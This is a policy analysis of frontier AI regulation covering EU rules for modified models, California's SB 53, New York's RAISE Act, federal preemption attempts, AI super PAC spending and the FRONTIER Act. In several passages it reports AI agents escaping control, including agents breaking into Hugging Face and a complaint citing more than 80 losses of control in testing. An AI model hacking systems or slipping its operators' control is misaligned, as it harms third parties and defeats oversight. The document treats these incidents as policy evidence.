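A startup that makes only a small change to an open-weight model doesn't become a provider. If the original developer put the model on the EU market, for instance by uploading it to a public repository, that developer remains responsible for the original version. If the model has systemic risk, the developer should probably also have considered what others would do with the weights. The European Commission shifts responsibility to the modifier when the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes. If the model has no systemic risk, the general-purpose rules don't require anyone to test either version for catastrophic risk.

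But if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider, however little it changed the model. The startup with the €20 fine-tune would owe documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary for a model it didn't train, plus the safety duties if the model had systemic risk. The rule that limits a modifier's duties to its modification wouldn't obviously help, because these duties would come from selling the product, not from the fine-tuning. The open-source exemption probably wouldn't help either, because it's hard to call a license open if it excludes a whole market. This may be the harshest outcome in the guidelines for a small firm, and it can result from a single clause in a foreign developer's license.

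Some modified models still have no provider. A hobbyist who removes the safeguards and posts the new weights for free may not count as supplying a model under the Act, because the definition requires commercial activity. Once a company builds those weights into a product, the rules for AI systems apply regardless of compute. For example, Mayer Brown reports that since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against this. But someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home never sells a product. To prevent that misuse, the Act relies on the original developer's risk assessment before release, which it requires only for models with systemic risk.

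## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The new law, also written by Wiener, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't ban risky releases or require audits or the ability to shut models down.

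### Two tiers of developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A big company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties on large developers by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

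| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
| Risks from models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
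| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, plus nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
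| Civil penalty | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer below the revenue threshold still has several duties, though its report on a new model could fit on an ordinary product page. The penalty applies only to large developers, so it is less clear what happens if a smaller one ignores its duties. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the attorney general might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices.

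Under SB 53, whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has itself used. A startup that uses little computing power to fine-tune another company's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, and California didn't need anything like the EU's one-third test.

A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what it does in response. The framework must also cover outside evaluation, protection against theft and the risks of models used only inside the company. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could write that it never uses outside evaluators and still comply, as long as that was true.

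SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

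### How the bill shrank

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI, which published its final report in June 2025. The report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow those recommendations. The early July version of the bill covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue.

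Legislators proposed the first revenue threshold. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set it at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee also added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop, but this requirement was dropped before the end of the summer.

| Subject | Before the September amendments | Final law |
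|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Models covered | A covered developer's foundation models of any size | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the definitions | The attorney general | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| When loss of control is reportable | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury, or amounts to a catastrophe |
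| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

It is only partly clear who asked for these changes. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not match each change to an opponent. Wiener told the committee that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters. So both Newsom's office and industry took part in the negotiations.

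The $500 million threshold probably didn't come from the main technology trade groups, because they objected to it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, and quoted the governor's working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

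This letter is the closest thing to a request for entrenchment in the history of SB 53, because groups representing large companies asked California to put smaller competitors under the same rules. But they also asked for a lower penalty, a more flexible reporting deadline and 60 days to correct mistakes before any enforcement. Companies that wanted heavy rules to burden their rivals wouldn't have asked for most of that. The letter looks more like an attempt to weaken the bill with every available argument, including one Newsom had already used in his veto.

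Removing the revenue threshold would have affected only the few smaller companies able to pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. It would have covered DeepSeek only if DeepSeek had trained a model with that much compute. The letter also described the bill as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers still had lighter duties under it.

Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million helped mid-sized developers. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, a developer with $300 million in revenue would save up to 0.67% of its revenue. Exempting models below the computing threshold helped only the large developers, because the earlier text had applied the duties to their smaller models but never to small developers' models of that size. Large developers also gained the most from the lower penalty and the removal of the audits.

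All of this supports the charge that SB 53 was diluted. The San Francisco Public Press argued in *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late changes to whom the law protects. The Assembly committee noted that contractors had lost their protection, including auditors and the red-teamers who try to make a model misbehave. These contractors may be the outsiders most likely to find problems a company would rather keep quiet.

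### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and was the only leading developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, the company said it would prefer a federal law but didn't want to wait for one. It also argued that labs would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and that a common legal standard would reduce that pressure.

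SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had asked for in its letters on SB 1047, including the 15-day reporting deadline, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. That doesn't mean Anthropic wrote the bill, since the governor's working group also favored transparency.

OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on the list of supporters or the list of opponents. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, the company had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of separate California rules. The final law allows this in a limited form, letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

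The big developers could also let their trade associations argue for them. Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, while CCIA, TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and labor unions and many AI safety organizations supported it.

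One of the working group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and has since joined Anthropic. His new job is listed in the author notes of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out the law. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI, and one of the report's writers works at the state office that receives incident reports. Cuéllar moved after the bill had passed, and few people know this subject well enough to do any of these jobs. Still, people who study regulatory capture worry about this kind of movement between rule-makers and companies.

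### What a duty adds to a promise

Most of the leading labs were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic told legislators that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The legislature wrote into the law that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. A developer can satisfy the duty to report on a new model with the "system card" that many labs already publish.

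SB 53 introduced some new requirements for labs, which must now send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, report serious incidents by a legal deadline, and give safety staff an anonymous channel with monthly updates on any investigation. The largest change, however, was to make the labs' existing promises legally binding, so that a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own framework.

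The law also binds companies that had done less. The legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. xAI, for example, was slow to finish its framework. Anthropic gains from the law because competitors can no longer legally skip this work to release models sooner. The law raises rivals' costs, but only to a level that Anthropic already pays. If the work is worth doing, requiring rivals to do it is a benefit of the law and no reason to suspect it.

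A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It can still weaken its commitments, and how much the disclosure matters depends on whether customers, journalists or legislators react.

SB 53 makes companies' safety promises enforceable but lets them write those promises themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab commits to testing every model for 30 days and another to testing "as appropriate". If both test for 20 days, only the first has broken the law. Lawyers may push frameworks toward vague wording that nobody can violate. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care might have discouraged this, but SB 53 doesn't include it.

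### Missing risk tiers

OpenAI's first year under the law shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

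OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control. If so, OpenAI didn't assess the danger its agents had just demonstrated by breaking into Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the allegation, and the outcome may depend largely on whether OpenAI made the assessments without publishing them.

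Because of SB 53, a small nonprofit, the Midas Project, could compare two public documents and point to a possible violation by OpenAI. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". Without the law, the group could have complained only that OpenAI had failed to keep a voluntary promise.

The penalty is small, though. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. For a company as large as OpenAI, the embarrassment of a fine probably matters more than the money.

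### The incident that didn't count

California said the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although an incident-reporting law might seem meant for such an event. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI disclosed the attack on its own.

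The September 2025 amendments may be why the law did not cover the attack. The earlier text would have required developers to report a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". That would have included the attack if the cost of dealing with a break-in counts as such damage. The bill's opponents had wanted a narrower law, and within a year it had failed to cover a serious incident. Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that Newsom had been wrong to choose the weaker approach over SB 1047.

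There is no public count of the incidents developers have reported under the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will produce its first summary on or after January 1, 2027, combining the reports and leaving out company names. The Carnegie report, which broadly supports the law, says California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

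On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. It was the first major lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

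Darren Kimura, a technology executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that OpenAI could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than its competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It therefore had an obvious interest in making other labs adopt similar safeguards. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything OpenAI did in 2025.

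But the request also addresses the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and a legislator with no interest in OpenAI's profits might have proposed the same thing. The effect on competition would depend on which duties the law imposed and on whom. A security team is largely a fixed cost, while the computing needed to monitor a model probably grows with the amount of training. Legislators could also limit the new duties to large frontier developers. OpenAI had other reasons to ask, since it was trying to repair its reputation and could expect regulators to investigate.

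### California's suit against OpenAI

The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in mid-November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

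Some of Bonta's allegations nevertheless resemble violations of SB 53, including that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He probably used older laws partly because they allow stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to fix the danger. Unfair competition claims can also rest on violations of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

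According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had to report a case only if it injured someone or met another of SB 53's narrow definitions. The complaint also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta needed an investigation to get even the number, which suggests that SB 53 gives the state too little information about failures short of a disaster.

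### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, and would have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

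Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that replaced most of it with provisions similar to California's. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, so developers will deal with regulators who work on AI full time. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

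OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version. By then, California already required large developers to do most of the same work, so a second law of this kind added little to their obligations. The leading labs accepted the bill after its strictest parts were removed, which fits an effort to weaken regulation better than an effort to shut out competitors.

Illinois followed with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and according to the Carnegie report, SB 53 inspired the other two states' laws. A developer can probably reuse much of its California framework in the other two states. The extra burden comes from differences between the laws, such as New York's shorter deadline, and each one adds a fixed cost. Large developers have complained about this burden,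 and many want a single federal rule instead.

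## The push to override state AI laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Since the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. One of their main arguments is that a startup can't afford to follow a different set of rules in every state. If they are right, state laws that each impose only a light burden could together become a barrier to startups.

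### Four attempts in fourteen months

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban would have stopped states from regulating far more than frontier models, including chatbots and hiring software. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote understates support for the ban, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted for removal after a compromise failed.

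The White House then tried to put the same ban into a defense bill and failed, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, is not a neutral source, though she later proposed a narrower preemption clause herself.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law alone. The privacy group EPIC contends that federal agencies can't either, and has contested every federal preemption move since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit can still make a legislature hesitate, but Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois later enacted its own law.

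The fourth attempt was bipartisan. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a clause that would preempt any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The clause would expire after three years and would exempt laws that apply to everyone, ordinary lawsuits for damages, and laws on how people use or deploy AI.

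Trahan's office named some of the state laws the draft would override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI content. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft gives that word no separate meaning.

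Unlike the ten-year ban, the draft paired the override of state laws with federal requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor to check it. The maximum fine was $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. If California counted a month-long violation as a single violation, the maximum fine for it could have been 30 times as high under the draft.

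Safety groups objected anyway. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill turned the floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces. Some critics also expected the clause to reach further than its wording suggests. Their fear is plausible because development and use are hard to separate. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging suicide, the law would appear to regulate use. But if a company could comply only by retraining its model, its lawyers could argue that the state was regulating development.

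As of early December 2026, none of these attempts had produced a federal law overriding state AI laws, and SB 53 remained in force. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would pass a bill of their choosing after the election, before the new Congress arrived. But the Senate bill under discussion, from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, appeared far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

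Democrats then won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicted a stronger safety bill with narrower preemption early in 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that Trump could still veto it. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

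### How many small laws could add up

The argument about startups is strongest for a small company that sells software online, which may have customers in all 50 states within a week of opening. For each state law, the company has to write documents, perhaps test its product, and pay a lawyer to read the law. These costs are mostly fixed, so they take up a smaller share of a large company's budget. The startup also has to track bills that may never pass, because one of them could require a change to its product.

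How fast the costs grow depends on how much work the company can reuse. If the first law costs *c*, there are *n* states with such laws, and the company can reuse a share *r* of its work in each additional state, the total is

$$C = c\,[\,1 + (n-1)(1-r)\,]$$

Suppose complying with the first state law costs $15,000 for one product, roughly the top of the European Commission's 2021 estimate for a high-risk AI system. If ten states have such laws and a startup with $1 million in sales can't reuse any of its compliance work, it would pay $150,000, or 15% of its revenue. If it can reuse 80% of the work for each later law, the total falls to $42,000, or 4.2%. A company with $1 billion in sales would pay at most 0.015% of its revenue for the same product.

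The number of state laws matters less than how they differ. If one law is simply stricter than another, a company can follow the stricter one everywhere. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours meets California's deadlines and New York's 72-hour deadline. But if two states define the same risk differently or require different tests, a company has to do separate work for each.

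Prominent opponents of state laws have often asserted this burden without measuring it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes the leaders of Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors, warning of "a patchwork of regulation", but they didn't estimate its cost. Andreessen Horowitz's figures against SB 1047 were for training budgets, not compliance costs. The European Commission did estimate compliance costs, but only for a single law, so its estimate can't show how much ten overlapping state laws would cost.

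### Laws that spare startups and laws that don't

State AI laws differ widely in whom they cover. The table compares some of the main ones and shows what the June 2026 draft would probably have done to them.

| State law | Main duty | Small companies | Under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | Exempt from the heaviest duties | Displaced |
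| California's AB 2013 | Publish a summary of training data | Covered | Displaced |
| California's SB 243 | Protect users of companion chatbots, for example from encouragement to harm themselves | Covered | Probably spared |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Don't use AI that discriminates in employment, and tell workers about its use | Covered, even with one employee | Spared |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed | Guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending | Employers with under 50 workers excused from some duties, but small software developers covered | Probably spared for the most part |

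The patchwork argument is a good one against the laws on hiring, chatbots and discrimination. A ten-person startup that sells résumé-screening software could have to comply with Colorado's law as a developer and help its customers comply with Illinois's, which is a real burden when it competes with a large company that has a legal team for each state. A state can still have good reasons to cover the startup, since discrimination harms an applicant just as much when the software comes from a small firm.

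The argument mostly fails against the frontier safety laws. The résumé startup has no obligations under SB 53 because it has never trained a model using 10^26 operations, and it would still have none if ten more states passed laws with the same exemptions. The cost of complying with hiring laws is therefore not a reason to oppose SB 53.

The June draft would have done little for such a startup. It would have displaced the frontier laws, which don't apply to small companies, and left in place most of the laws that affect such a startup. The main exception is AB 2013, which it would have displaced. That law requires even small companies to publish a data summary if they train a generative model. The ten-year ban would have helped startups much more, but only by removing protections for job applicants and chatbot users without replacing them.

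A better reason for drawing the line where the draft did is that a developer trains a model once and releases it across the country, so 50 different rules on how to train it make little sense. Hiring and lending, by contrast, happen in a particular place, and states have long regulated them. This is an argument for a single national rule on frontier models, but it has little to do with protecting startups.

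### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture in this dispute came on October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

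Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would prefer a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress hadn't produced one, as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could benefit everyone in the industry. He compared the disclosures to the labels on food and medicine, and said that early transparency could help AI avoid the restrictive regulation that nuclear power had faced.

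A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement rebutting what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He also said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximize helpful uses of AI and minimize harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, which had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks.

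Some facts supported Sacks's accusation. Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53, and Nolan reports that it had repeatedly opposed the ten-year ban. But these facts don't make Anthropic principally responsible for state regulation. Nonprofits sponsored SB 53, Wiener modeled it on the report by Newsom's working group, and Anthropic had declined to support the first versions of SB 1047. Sacks also didn't link the company to the laws on hiring or discrimination. As for the damage to startups, SB 53 hadn't yet taken effect and, as Clark pointed out, its thresholds would exempt nearly all of them.

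Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". This is a fair complaint about who gets to decide, because people in other states didn't elect California's legislature. But it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because if companies follow California's rules everywhere, they in practice have one set of rules.

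Sacks's charge would have been harder to answer if he had pointed out only that Anthropic, by opposing the ten-year ban, helped to preserve every state AI law, including those that do burden startups. Anthropic could have asked Congress to block the hiring and chatbot laws and leave the safety laws alone. Still, it's hard to see how Anthropic gains from the burden on startups. Many of them build their products on models like Claude, so Anthropic loses customers if a law drives them out of business.

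### What large developers gain from one rule

Large developers want preemption too, and the cost of paperwork can't be the main reason. If each frontier law cost a developer $2 million a year, and none of the work for one law could be reused for another, three laws would cost $6 million a year, or 0.06% of a $10 billion annual revenue. Developers are probably more worried about the next state law. Trahan writes that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent safety audits of frontier labs, and Massachusetts is considering evaluations every four months. A federal law that overrides the states would stop them from adding stricter requirements, at least until it expired.

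This makes preemption look more like a way to weaken regulation than a way to shut out competitors. The ten-year ban would have freed the largest labs from state safety rules without imposing any federal ones. Startups would have benefited from the end of the hiring and chatbot laws, so both groups had a reason to support the bill.

The June draft imposed licensed audits and daily fines on large developers. It drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some industry groups apparently didn't think three years without state laws on model development were worth accepting those terms.

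Fortune (2026) judged that a slow Congress helps Leading the Future while a patchwork of state laws helps Anthropic and its allies. But the two usually occur together, because states have more reason to pass laws when Congress does nothing. State laws may also help Anthropic by making other companies more willing to accept a federal standard. That would fit Clark's account of why the company supported SB 53, and it would also make supporting state laws a good lobbying strategy.

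### What the money bought

The argument over state laws soon moved into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would align with Sacks's approach to regulation. A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later.

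| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through an affiliated nonprofit, and Dario Amodei |
| Money raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026, for the nonprofit |

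The fundraising totals come from the groups themselves, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit, Public First Action, citing the risks of misuse and of models escaping their users' control. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation can be used to influence the election of a candidate. That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because money for public education lets a group spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

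Brockman's support for Leading the Future fits poorly with the theory that state safety laws protect large labs from startups. He leads OpenAI, one of the largest labs, and he spent his own money to stop such laws, alongside Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in startups. If the laws gave OpenAI an advantage over the companies that Andreessen Horowitz funds, he was funding an effort to remove that advantage.

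The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law, and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge found a slightly lower combined total, $21.3 million, in campaign finance records. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown other legislators that writing such a law could draw millions of dollars in spending against them, but it had not gotten an opponent of such laws into Congress.

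Most of the candidates it backed in the primaries won, though many were favorites. CNBC counted 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won and one had lost. Sledge found that by late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

Leading the Future did much worse in November. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups put into competitive races backed losers.

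These results can't show what voters think of preemption. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so a bad year for Republicans explains much of the outcome. Voters also approved limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but those measures were about local construction, not who regulates AI models. In a poll Fortune described in June, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

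The election results may matter more to politicians, who had feared the industry's super PACs. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear them less now, which would make a broad preemption law harder to pass. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the group's largest donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

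## The federal frontier AI proposals of 2026

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their discussion draft in June 2026, then turned its rules for the most capable models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced in the House in July. By September, Anthropic was circulating its own draft to a few congressional offices. Congress has passed neither. The two texts cover much of the same ground, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much regulation a leading developer was prepared to ask for.

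### Three tiers of developer

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing test as SB 53, so it covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers add duties. To reach either one, a company must pass both a revenue test and an AI spending test, each measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates.

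| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee; summarize internal risks every three months | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

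The middle tier's revenue threshold is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of SB 53's $500 million. Its spending threshold, about $333 million a year, mostly determines which companies fall in the tier. The tier therefore covers startups that have raised billions but sold very little, which SB 53 leaves in its lighter tier. It excludes companies that have large revenue from other products but spend modestly on AI.

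If the middle tier's duties cost $2 million a year, the figure used earlier for a fixed compliance cost, they would take up 0.6% of the AI budget of a company right at the spending line. They would equal 12% of revenue for a company right at the revenue line, but a company that spends 20 times its revenue on AI relies on investors' money, so the percentage of its AI budget is more useful.

The bill is mostly stricter than SB 53. SB 53 lets a developer comply by writing a vague framework and following it, whereas under the bill a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, even for the smallest frontier developers, for which SB 53 specifies no penalty. The bill also requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether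 or not anyone gets hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule. Unlike SB 53, however, the bill does not protect whistleblowers.

Registration differs from a license because the Under Secretary cannot refuse a proper filing. A large developer must still have a current filing to develop or operate a frontier model. To register, it names its offices, contacts and main owners, and pays a fee that covers the cost of running the register.

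### What the verifiers do

The yearly audit in the middle tier checks whether a company has followed its own framework. At the top tier, an independent verification organization has the harder task of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so the verifier's methods will matter a lot.

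A would-be verifier must send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and staff. The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The developer then chooses one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted documents.

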